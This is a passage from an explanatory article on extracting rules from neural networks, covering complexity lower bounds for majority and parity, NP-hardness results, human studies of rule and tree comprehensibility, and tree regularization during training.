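| 3-of-6 | 60 | 0.227 | 6.1% |
| 2-of-4 | 12 | 0.138 | 7.7% |
| 2-of-3 | 6 | 0.099 | 10.0% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 33.0% |

With β = 0, the loss is just the error, and the 3-of-6 rule has the lowest loss. With β = 0.3, its loss rises to 0.061 + 0.3 × 0.227 = 0.129, and the 2-of-4 rule has the lowest loss, at 0.118. Repeating this for many values of β and averaging over a layer's units gives a curve of error against complexity for that layer.

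Odense and d'Avila Garcez traced such curves for three networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, followed by a layer of 128 units and a softmax layer, which turns those units' values into a probability for each digit. To keep errors from building up, the researchers computed each layer's inputs with the network instead of with the rules for earlier layers.

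In the two networks trained in the usual way, the layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe. Some error remained however complex the rules became. A better search might have reduced it, but on small networks the method came within a few percentage points of CORELS, a slower program that finds optimal rule lists. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function like the logistic, the rules could be made much simpler than with ReLU before their error rose significantly.

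The softmax layer of these two networks was easy to describe. Two further networks, for clothing and for recognising 40 people's faces, gave similar results. The table shows how often the rules match the softmax units, with complexity in brackets:

| Data | β = 0 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.6% (0.70) | 98.7% (0.06) |
| Clothing | 99.3% (0.28) | 98.8% (0.06) |
| Faces | 100% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.02) |

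These percentages are for individual output units, so they look better than percentages for the network's final answer would. With ten digits, a rule that never recognises a given digit is right about 90% of the time. If each of ten rules is wrong on 1.3% of images, up to 13% of images have at least one wrong rule.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez found no accurate rules, at any complexity, for the softmax layer of the third digit network. In that network, the earlier layers first learned to reconstruct images, and only the softmax layer learned to classify them. However, its 128-unit layer was easier to describe than those of the other two networks.

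Even the good rules match the network only on ordinary images. The researchers altered 1,000 digit images slightly so that the network misclassified all of them, then replaced its softmax layer with the most complex rules. The rules classified 376 of the images correctly, so they disagreed with the network on at least those.

The conditions in the softmax rules also refer to hidden units. Explaining those units in terms of pixels would require rules for the earlier layers, and Odense argues that the complete set would be no more accurate than the rules for the worst layer. He therefore extracts rules only from the last layer and uses pictures to show which parts of an image activate the hidden units in those rules.

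## Why can some networks not be described by few rules?

*NN2Rules* extracts 12,802 rules from a nine-unit network, but fewer rules might describe the same network. Some functions, however, provably have no short rule set. Majority and parity are the simplest examples, and small networks can compute both.

### Majority

A single threshold unit with 21 yes/no inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −10.5 outputs 1 when at least 11 inputs are on. Suppose a set of plain rules for class 1 matches this unit on every input.

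1. Every rule requires at least 11 inputs to be on. Suppose a rule required only ten. Turn those ten on and all the others off. The rule still applies, but the unit gives 0, so the rule is wrong.
2. Take an input pattern with exactly 11 inputs on. Some rule must cover it. That rule requires at least 11 inputs to be on, and only these 11 are, so it requires exactly these 11.
3. Two different patterns of this kind therefore need two different rules. There are C(21,11) = 352,716 ways to choose 11 inputs from 21, so the set has at least 352,716 rules.

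One rule for each choice of 11 inputs is also enough. The shortest rule set therefore has exactly 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each, or almost 3.9 million conditions in total. Writing rules for class 0 and making class 1 the default takes just as many rules, because the unit outputs 0 when at least 11 inputs are off. A decision tree has to separate both classes, so it needs at least 352,716 leaves for each, or 705,432 in total.

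Units with unequal weights can be much easier to describe with few rules. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) gives a fast test for one such kind of unit. The algorithm starts with the input that has the largest weight. If that input is enough to switch the unit on, or if the unit cannot switch on without it, the algorithm records one condition and moves on to the next input. For example, a unit might have weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and switch on when the weights of its active inputs add up to at least 1. Without x₁, the others add up to only 0.8, so x₁ is necessary. The rest must then contribute 0.5. Without x₂ they reach only 0.4, so x₂ is also necessary, and any one of the last four inputs is then enough. This gives four rules, such as IF x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ THEN 1.

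A unit with n inputs that passes this test at every step needs at most n plain rules. The majority unit fails at the first step because none of its inputs is sufficient or necessary.

### Parity

Parity gives class 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. A network with one hidden layer of n threshold units can compute it for n inputs. The first unit is on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The alternating sum of their outputs, h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − …, is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 when an even number are. With three inputs on, for example, it is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

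A rule for parity that leaves out an input applies to two patterns that differ only in that input. One has an odd number of inputs on and the other an even number, so the rule is wrong about one of them. Every correct rule must therefore mention all n inputs, so it covers only one pattern. Half of the 2ⁿ patterns are odd, so parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules with n conditions each. For eight inputs, these are the 128 rules that DeepRED extracted from its XOR network. For 20 inputs, there are 524,288.

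### What approximation saves

Approximate descriptions of the majority unit can be far smaller than exact ones. Suppose all patterns of the 21 inputs are equally common, and a tree tests only x₁ and gives its value as the class. The other 20 inputs split evenly between on and off with a probability of 184,756 ÷ 2²⁰, or 17.6%. When they do, x₁ determines the majority and the tree is right. Otherwise the other inputs determine the majority, and the tree is right half the time. Its fidelity is 17.6% + 82.4% ÷ 2 = 58.8%.

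A larger tree can test more of the inputs and give the majority among those. The same kind of calculation gives:

| Inputs the tree may test | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 58.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 63.4% |
| 5 | 20 | 67.1% |
| 11 | 924 | 76.5% |
| 15 | 12,870 | 82.9% |
| 21 | 705,432 | 100% |

Trees of another shape might have somewhat higher fidelity with the same number of leaves. Still, the first 20 leaves give 67% fidelity, and the next 900 or so add less than ten percentage points.

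For parity, approximation saves almost nothing. If a path through the tree leaves out even one input, exactly half of the patterns that reach its leaf are odd, so the tree is right about half of them. Only a path that tests all the inputs does better, and it covers a single pattern. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ patterns, so a tree with 1,000 leaves has a fidelity of at most

½ + 1,000 ÷ (2 × 2²⁰) ≈ 50.05%

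A default class alone already reaches 50%. To reach 90%, a tree would need almost 840,000 leaves.

### The choice of language

Both functions take one line in a language that can count:

- IF at least 11 of the 21 inputs are on THEN 1
- IF the number of inputs that are on is odd THEN 1

The length of a description depends on the language as well as the network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare their complexity score to Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. But they measure length in disjunctive normal form (DNF), so the majority rule gets the highest possible score for 21 inputs, although it takes only one sentence to state in English.

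However, no language can describe every function briefly. There are 2 to the power of 2²⁰ ways to assign two classes to the patterns of 20 binary inputs, a number with more than 315,000 digits. The number of 1,000-character texts that can be written with 100 different characters has only about 2,000 digits. Whichever language is used, almost all of these functions therefore have no description of that length. Training doesn't pick functions at random, so we can infer little from this about a particular trained network.

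A richer rule language also helps only if the extraction method finds the short form. Liu and colleagues extended their algorithm to recognise M-of-N conditions, but it misses some of them. For example, a unit with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29 switches on when at least three of the first six inputs are on, and the seventh never matters. The algorithm detects only M-of-N conditions that involve all the inputs, so it misses this one and produces a nested formula with 34 conditions.

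### The cost of finding and checking rules

Even when a short description exists, it can be hard to find. Golea (1996) showed in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* that extracting rules from a trained network is in many cases NP-hard, as is learning them directly from data. Most researchers doubt that any method can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, because it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

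A proof by Liu and colleagues shows how little it takes. Their network has two hidden threshold units with the same input weights, say 3, 5, 9 and 14. The first is on when the sum reaches 16, and the second when it reaches 17. The output is 1 only when the first is on and the second is off, so the sum must be exactly 16. No selection of these four numbers adds up to 16, so the network always gives 0. (If we raised both thresholds by one, the output would be 1 for 3 + 14, among others.)

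The shortest description of this network has no rules, only the default class 0. But to prove it correct, one has to show that no selection adds up to 16. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard when there are many very large numbers. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids trying every input pattern when the weights are small whole numbers and there are few hidden units. With no limit on the number of hidden units, the problem is NP-hard even if all the weights are −1, 0 or 1.

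The majority function is the reverse case, since its shortest DNF is enormous but the pattern that DNF follows is easy to write down. The size of a description and the difficulty of finding it are therefore separate obstacles.

Checking rules that someone else has extracted isn't easy either. As with ReLU networks, checking a single rule is co-NP-complete for networks of threshold units with weights of −1, 0 and 1, according to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*. The paper also considers two questions about a rule set as a whole:

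- Could any ReLU network obey all the rules at once?
- Do the rules leave at most one permitted output for every input?

For ordinary, linear and M-of-N conditions, it is co-NP-hard (at least as hard as the co-NP-complete problems) to check whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the output for every input. Two rules can contradict each other only on inputs where both apply, and finding such an input may take a long search. Both questions are trivial for rules such as "if x₁ rises, the output does not fall". A network with any constant output obeys every rule of this kind, so the rules never conflict and never determine the output.

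The same paper proves that a finite set of ordinary, linear or M-of-N rules cannot exactly describe a ReLU network whose output is a number that varies with the input. For example, if a rule limits the output to between 1 and 2 whenever the input is in that range, another network could follow a slightly different curve within those limits and still satisfy the rule. This result doesn't apply to rules that predict classes, for which exact lists of rules exist.

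All these results are about guarantees for every network, and many practical cases are easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. They cite measurements showing that better algorithms and hardware have made one important type of solver between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

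### Answering questions with a rule set

People usually want to use a rule set to answer questions about the classifier. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021), Audemard, Bellart and colleagues studied nine such questions and asked which kinds of description let a computer answer them in polynomial time.

Their example is a classifier that recognises hollyhocks from four yes/no features: deciduous foliage (x₁), heart-shaped leaves (x₂), large flowers (x₃) and a light green stem (x₄). Two rules describe it exactly:

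- IF x₁ AND x₂ THEN hollyhock
- IF x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄ THEN hollyhock

For a plant that has all four features, the nine questions and their answers are:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of its features that a plant could keep, losing the rest, and stay in the class? | Two (x₁ and x₂) |
| Which feature values guarantee the class, with none to spare? | x₁ and x₂, for example |
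| What are the most similar plants in the other class? | The same plant without x₁ |
| How many of the 16 possible plants are not hollyhocks? | 11 |
| Which plants are they? | A list of the 11 |
| Which features must a hollyhock have? | x₁ |
| Which features make no difference? | None |
| Can gaining a feature turn a hollyhock into something else? | No |
| In how many features can a hollyhock differ from this plant? | Two at most |

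All nine questions are tractable for decision trees (where the answer may be a very long list, this means polynomial time per item). Unless P = NP, none of them is tractable for DNF rule sets, ordered rule lists, random forests or two kinds of neural network.

The difference arises because rules can overlap, whereas the leaves of a tree cannot. Every input to a tree reaches exactly one leaf, so one can count the inputs at each leaf and add up the counts. The first hollyhock rule covers four plants and the second covers two, but together they cover only five, because the plant with all four features satisfies both. With hundreds of rules, it becomes very hard to keep track of the overlaps.

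The default class can also make a rule set hard to understand. An input gets the default class if it fails at least one condition of every rule. To find out whether any such input exists, one has to choose a condition to violate in each rule without the choices contradicting each other. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A reader may therefore understand every rule in a large set and still be unable to tell whether the classifier ever assigns the default class.

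This is an argument for trees, but the time is polynomial in the size of the description, and a tree can be much larger than an equivalent set of rules. Suppose 20 inputs form ten pairs, and the class is 1 if both inputs of any pair are on. Ten rules with two conditions each describe this. The 1,024 patterns with exactly one input on in each pair all get class 0, and to confirm this, a tree has to test the off input in each pair. No two of these patterns can share a leaf, so the tree has more than 1,000 leaves. There seems little reason to prefer it to the ten rules, especially since a computer can check all of the roughly one million patterns of 20 inputs.

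The perfect score for trees also depends on the choice of questions. In 2020, Barceló, Monet and colleagues, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, had compared decision trees, single threshold units and ReLU networks on four questions about yes/no inputs:

| Question | Tree | Threshold unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to an input that changes its class? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
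| Do certain values guarantee the class? | Polynomial | Polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Harder still |
| How many inputs with certain values get class 1? | Polynomial | Counting version of an NP-complete problem | Counting version of an NP-complete problem |

Finding the smallest set of values that guarantees the class is hard even for trees. Audemard and colleagues asked only for a set from which nothing can be removed, which is easier to find but may be larger than necessary. For a threshold unit, the smallest set is easy to find, but counting is hard. Neither of these two models is easier than the other on all four questions, and ReLU networks are never easier than either.

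Computational complexity measures how much work a computer has to do as descriptions grow, but people mostly want to understand small descriptions. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that it is the right definition of interpretability.

### Real data may be easier

Majority and parity may be hard to describe only because the calculations above treat every input pattern as equally common. Real inputs are often correlated. Suppose the 21 inputs are symptoms of one disease, and each matches the presence or absence of the disease 90% of the time, independently of the others. The majority then almost always matches it too, so a tree that tests one symptom agrees with the majority unit about 90% of the time instead of 58.8%. A tree with six leaves that tests up to three symptoms agrees about 97% of the time. Parity also becomes easier if, for example, at most one input is ever on. The answer is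 then 1 whenever any input is on, which takes 20 rules with one condition each.

Liu and colleagues found short rules on two real datasets. They trained networks of three different designs on the votes of 232 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and extracted the same description from all three. It classifies a member as a Democrat in either of these cases:

- The member voted against a freeze on physicians' fees.
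- The member voted for the budget resolution, against a ban on anti-satellite tests and for cutting back the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

This description matches the member's real party in 98.3% of cases. On 5,644 mushrooms, all three networks again gave the same description. It classifies a mushroom as edible if the mushroom smells of almonds, anise or nothing and its spore print is not green. This is right for 99.7% of the mushrooms.

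Liu and colleagues report accuracy rather than fidelity, but the two should be close here. They stopped training when the average loss fell below 0.02, so a network could misclassify at most about 3% of its examples. They also used the same data to extract and test the rules. The voting records cover at most 232 of the 65,536 possible voting patterns, so the results provide little evidence about the rest.

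The amount of training also mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained one of the mushroom networks for much longer, the extracted description grew to more than 20 conditions, even though they allowed at most three per conjunction. They suspect the network overfitted. The short description was already right on nearly all the mushrooms, so the extra conditions can have corrected very few mistakes. A network may therefore become much harder to describe while its answers on the data hardly change.

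Some real networks, such as Craven's promoter networks, seem to resemble the majority unit. Researchers have to check case by case whether a short description exists for the inputs that matter.

### When a network contains a small tree

A theory of extraction could help predict when a small tree exists and how much work it takes to find. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proposes such a theory. Distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it. The algorithm receives the network, including its weights, and a sample of inputs from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a simpler model with a fidelity of at least 1 − ε, meaning that the model disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of inputs from that distribution.

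The easiest case is a network that depends on only a few of its inputs. Suppose it has 1,000 yes/no inputs but only five matter. Given two patterns with different classes, one can change half of the inputs on which they differ, see whether the class changes, and keep halving. About ten queries find one input that matters. Once all five are known, 32 more queries give the class for every combination of them. This works for any architecture because it needs only the network's outputs.

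Decision trees are harder. Boix-Adserà notes that finding the tree remains NP-hard for a method that only queries the network. To get around this, the theory uses the values of the hidden units and makes two assumptions:

1. The network computes exactly the same function as some small decision tree.
2. For every path that starts at the top of that tree, some weighted sum of the hidden units' values is 1 when all the conditions on the path hold and 0 otherwise. The weights in this sum must not be too large.

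The second assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which many experiments on trained networks support for various features. If the tree first tests x₃ and, when x₃ is on, tests x₇, there must be a weighted sum that equals 1 exactly when x₃ is on, another that equals 1 exactly when x₃ and x₇ are both on, and so on for the other paths.

The algorithm looks for these paths and then builds the tree:

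1. Start with the empty path and extend it by each possible condition.
2. For each resulting conjunction, try to fit a weighted sum of the hidden units' values to it. Extend the conjunction further if the fit is good, and stop there if it is poor.
3. Repeat until the conjunctions are as long as the tree is deep.
4. From all the conjunctions found, put together the tree that agrees best with the network on the sampled inputs.

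With 100 inputs there are about 2.4 billion conjunctions of five conditions, so the search has to discard most candidates early. Boix-Adserà proves that this works, because hidden units with bounded values and weights can represent only a limited number of different conjunctions. If all input patterns are equally common, the running time is polynomial. For other distributions it also grows with 2ʳ, where r is the depth of the tree. Even a small tree with 21 leaves can form a chain of 20 tests, which makes this factor about a million.

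Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks that had learned randomly generated trees with 100 inputs, using five trees at each depth from two to five. With the most thorough search, the algorithm recovered all the trees up to depth four. At depth five, it recovered four trees completely and matched the other on 97% of inputs, after testing only about 0.02% of the possible conjunctions. With the least thorough search, it matched the depth-five trees on only 69% to 81% of inputs.

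These are good results for networks that contain a small tree, and they suggest that extraction methods can gain a lot from looking at hidden units. But the first assumption excludes the majority unit and parity, and Boix-Adserà acknowledges that some networks learn functions with no small tree. The experiments can't show how common such networks are, because every network tested had learned from a small tree.

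The theory also gives only limited support to the argument from real data. That argument requires only a tree that agrees with the network on realistic inputs, whereas the theorem assumes a tree that matches it on every input. The second assumption must also hold on every input, and the algorithm checks it on random patterns, including combinations that never occur in practice. One could still run the algorithm on a network that resembles a small tree only on real data, but the guarantee would no longer apply. Boix-Adserà analyses how many sample inputs are needed to get close to the best available tree when none matches perfectly, but doesn't provide a fast way to find that tree.

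## How short must a rule set be for people to follow it?

In experiments, people usually take longer to use larger trees and rule sets. These experiments have not produced a general size limit, partly because the difficulty depends on the reader's task.

### Three tasks for a reader

Following a rule set can mean at least three things:

- Tracing one decision: the reader knows which rule produced an output and checks that its conditions hold.
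- Predicting an output: the reader gets a new input and works out which class the rules give it.
- Grasping the whole: the reader can describe what the rule set does in general, for example which variables matter and which cases it treats unusually.

Suppose a network diagnoses a disease when a patient has at least six of 11 symptoms. This is a smaller version of the majority unit from the previous section. Writing it as plain rules takes one rule for every choice of six symptoms, or 462 rules with six conditions each.

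Tracing a decision through this list is easy. If a computer reports that rule 317 applied to a patient, a doctor checks six symptoms and ignores the other 461 rules. Predicting an output by hand is much more work. For a patient with exactly six symptoms, only one rule applies, and the doctor reads about half the list on average before finding it. For a patient with five symptoms, the doctor must reject all 462 rules before using the default class.

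Few readers would grasp the whole list, because they would have to notice that it amounts to counting symptoms. If one rule were missing, the list would differ from the network on only one of the 2,048 possible combinations of symptoms, and a reader could easily overlook the omission. But anyone who knows the one-sentence version can do all three tasks.

### Experiments with tables and trees

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules in a credit-scoring experiment. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. They did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. With larger models, their answers were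 less accurate, slower and less confident, although this pattern was weaker in parts of the study.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, using features such as whether an animal lays eggs. The 69 respondents were researchers, university staff and students, mostly from computing, and 52 completed all the tasks.

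| Task | What respondents had to do | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change to put it in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

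Respondents almost always classified an animal correctly, which is a case of predicting an output. The "discover" task comes closest to grasping the whole tree, because it requires looking over all of it. More than a quarter of the answers to this task were wrong, even though no tree had more than 11 leaves. Data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%, so some of the difficulty may lie in knowing what to look for rather than in the amount of reading.

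The depth of the leaf that a respondent had to reach most strongly influenced time and perceived difficulty. Extra leaves elsewhere in the tree mattered less, and hardly at all when the answer was near the top. A large tree can therefore be quick to use if it handles the most common cases first. When respondents rated whole trees, however, the number of leaves correlated at 0.97 with the average difficulty rating. Counting leaves predicts how hard a small tree seems as a whole better than it predicts how long a particular question takes to answer.

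Counting conditions misses some of the other influences on how easily people follow a rule set. Respondents were slower and less accurate when they had to check a negated statement, and negation had a larger effect than the tree's depth or number of leaves. Piltaver and colleagues recommend avoiding negation in classifiers where possible, but "NOT x₅" and "x₅" each count as one condition.

On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents also rated a drawn tree 2.31 points more comprehensible than the same tree in plain text. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by a smaller margin of 1.92 points.

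### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied several kinds of complexity separately. Their rule sets recommended food or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right.

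The researchers recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already read such rules fairly well. The table shows how much each change added to the time for a correct answer:

| Change to the rule set | Range tested | Food | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
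| One more term in each conclusion | 2 to 5 | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 2 to 5 | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the reader must evaluate before using a rule. Each one added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either setting, and lines and terms had significant effects in only one. Some rule-learning methods try to reduce overlap between rules, but Lage and colleagues suggest that it might be better to focus on shortening the rules and limiting new concepts.

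None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the extra difficulty slowed people down rather than causing more errors. The type of question made more difference. In the experiment on length, deciding whether a change would matter took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predicting a recommendation, and people got it wrong more often. Going from two lines to ten added only about nine seconds.

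Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out within the rules than when it had a name and a separate definition. This seems to count against descriptions that keep intermediate results, such as Trieu and Son's logic programs, although writing out the concepts in this experiment made the rules only a little longer. A reader is better off with the intermediate results when substitution would turn 157 rules into 16.8 million, as in the earlier calculation for DeepRED.

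### Names that mean something

A new concept may also be more likely to help if the reader recognises it. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made predictions faster. In the study by Piltaver and colleagues, respondents rated a tree 1.54 points more comprehensible when its names were meaningful than when they were meaningless, although the number of nodes was the same.

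In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) simplify equations that predict loan defaults and fraud. On a credit-card dataset, they can typically reduce 30 variables to three with almost no loss of predictive performance. But the variables in that dataset are mostly anonymised mixtures of the original measurements. Given exact thresholds, an investigator could use a short rule such as "IF component A is high AND component B is low THEN fraud" to trace a decision or predict the output for a new transaction, but would learn nothing about what makes a transaction suspicious. Rules about a network's hidden units or internal features have the same problem until someone establishes what those units or features represent.

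### Why people sometimes prefer longer rules

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. People can apply a rule correctly and still find it absurd, or be convinced by a rule they have misunderstood.

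They showed 258 online participants pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. One pair offered these two reasons for calling a mushroom edible:

- IF the odour is anise THEN edible
- IF the gills are broad AND the stalk is smooth above the ring AND there is one ring AND the spore print is brown THEN edible

The rules in a pair mostly applied to similar numbers of cases and were right about equally often, but participants did not see those figures. The 1,002 judgments covered 158 pairs in four domains. The rank correlation between rule length and preference, which is positive if people tend to prefer longer rules, was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for the quality of life in cities. It was close to zero for traffic accidents and films, so participants did not tend to prefer shorter rules in any of the four domains.

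Part of this preference may come from misreading "and". In "he invited friends and colleagues", the word combines two groups, whereas in a rule it limits the rule to cases that meet both conditions. The researchers repeated the mushroom and city experiments with participants who first had to pass test questions about the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

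In another experiment, participants saw how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. They tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions, but the number of films a rule applied to made no clear difference. One pair contained a rule that was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and a longer one that was right for 29 of 55 (53%). A reader who looks only at percentages would choose the longer rule, although a one-point advantage means very little with so few films.

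Readers can also have good reasons to want a longer rule. Someone can recognise an elephant from "it has a trunk" but learns little from it about what elephants are like. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations that showed the weight of every attribute, for and against the diagnosis. An extraction method that deletes every redundant condition may remove what such an expert wants to see. But adding familiar conditions that the network does not use would make the rules more convincing and less informative about the network.

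These plausibility experiments are evidence about which rules people accept. None of them tested whether participants could apply the rules to new cases, so they do not show that people understand longer rules better.

### What a rule count can stand for

Counting rules or leaves is a reasonable way to compare descriptions that share a format and vocabulary, particularly if the reader has to go through every rule or leaf. Even then, the result can depend on what one counts. Fürnkranz and colleagues show two rule lists that both pick out the same 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. One has 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, while the other has 7 rules with 35. Tracing a decision is usually quicker with the first list, because most of its rules have a single condition, such as a foul odour. It is unclear which list a reader would find easier to remember.

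The count also cannot show how well people will use a description. The experiments by Piltaver and colleagues and Lage and colleagues tested at most 11 leaves and ten lines (plus definitions), so they provide little evidence about the lists of 77 or 280 rules in extraction papers. If each line of a 280-line list added about a second, as in the alien experiments, one prediction would take almost five minutes. But nobody knows whether that rate holds for such long lists, or whether readers would make mistakes or give up.

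People can't judge how faithful a description is by how easy it is to read. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people four versions of the same loan and fraud models: an equation, a verbal rule about which values were high or low, a scorecard with points, and a tally of conditions. With every version, respondents correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of their answers. They found all three simplified versions easier than the equation.

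On the loan data, however, the simplified versions did not rank applicants in the same order as the original model. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the shortened equation scored 0.85, the verbal rule 0.57 and the tally only 0.20. Participants saw no performance figures and could not have told from the tally's wording that its ranking was so different. The test was also easy, because participants were asked only about the effect of one condition, not the output for a whole applicant. The verbal rule does not specify what happens when only some of its seven conditions hold.

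Preferences also depended on the reader. The 14 respondents from finance chose the verbal rule in 57% of cases, while the 20 AI researchers chose the scorecard or the tally in 72%. These groups are small, but their choices give little reason to expect one format to suit everyone.

A more direct approach is to measure understanding and use the results to choose between descriptions. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes a study in which people were trained to use decision trees to identify suspected cancer cases that needed further tests. The researchers then built a model that predicts from a tree's characteristics how well people will understand it. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, this approach significantly improved people's understanding and classification of cases.

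## Can a network be trained, or replaced, so that short rules are enough?

The extraction methods described so far leave the network unchanged. If no short description fits it, they can only return a long or unfaithful one. One alternative is to train the network so that a short description fits. Another is to replace the network with short rules learned directly from the data.

### Penalising networks that need large trees

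Networks with different weights can be about equally accurate on the same data, and some may be much easier to describe than others. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, steer training towards the easier ones. Training normally minimises a loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Their method, tree regularization, adds a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Ω(W)

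W stands for all the network's weights, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Calculating Ω(W) takes three steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the classes it gives them.
2. Fit a decision tree to those classes.
3. Count the conditions that each example passes on its way to a leaf, and take the average.

Suppose the first condition in a tree settles 80% of cases and the other 20% need four more conditions. The average path length is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the number of nodes because a tree may need many nodes for a few unusual cases and still be quick to use on most. The measure is also consistent with the experiments by Piltaver and colleagues, in which leaf depth had the strongest influence on how long people took.

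However, training works by following the slope of the loss, and Ω(W) has no usable slope because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network that takes all the main network's weights as input and predicts the average path length. The prediction varies smoothly with the weights, so it can replace Ω(W) in the loss. The second network learns from recent versions of the main network, each paired with its true path length, and from some additional sets of weights. Retraining it once every 25 passes through the data adds about 4% to the training time on a speech task.

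The researchers tested the method on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The data came from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 53,236 patients with HIV and recordings of 630 speakers. The table shows how much higher the AUC was (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than for networks with ordinary penalties on large weights, at the same average path length:

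| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV, low CD4 cell count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, poor adherence to treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Speech, recognising sounds such as "b" and "g" | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

Short paths can still reduce accuracy. On HIV adherence, every method did poorly when paths were shorter than the range in the table. For predicting which sepsis patients need a ventilator, the network reached an AUC of 0.88 only at an average path length of 60, far too long to follow comfortably. A hybrid with a simpler statistical model reached the same AUC at 28.

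The networks were also more accurate than decision trees learned directly from the data. But this comparison pairs the network's AUC with the path length of the tree that mimics it, and the tree does not always agree with the network. Fidelity ranged from 81% for deaths in hospital to 93% for several other outcomes. A doctor who follows the tree by hand will not get all of the network's advantage, and may get little of it if the network does better mainly on cases where the tree disagrees with it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, call perfect fidelity undesirable in a sense, because they want the network to do better than a small tree on difficult cases.

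An expert on sepsis found the ventilator tree sensible because its variables all measure breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger. It gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one. Fidelity was also lowest for this outcome, so it is hard to know whether the odd pattern came from the network or only from the tree.

According to the 2019 paper, a tree that is both small and 95% faithful may not exist. The researchers therefore use several trees, one for each region of the input space, and experts choose the regions in advance. For example, doctors might separate surgical from non-surgical patients. The penalty applies only to the region whose tree has the longest average path. When the researchers instead penalised the sum of the average path lengths over all regions, the network sometimes gave every input in one region the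 same class.

On an artificial task with five regions, the results were:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| Large weights | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The researchers had built the task around the same regions, so the last method had information that the others lacked. It still had the best accuracy at short path lengths on four standard datasets, where a clustering program chose the regions. With a strong penalty, though, these networks did about as well as ordinary decision trees learned separately for each region, which leaves little reason to keep the network.

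### Retraining before extraction

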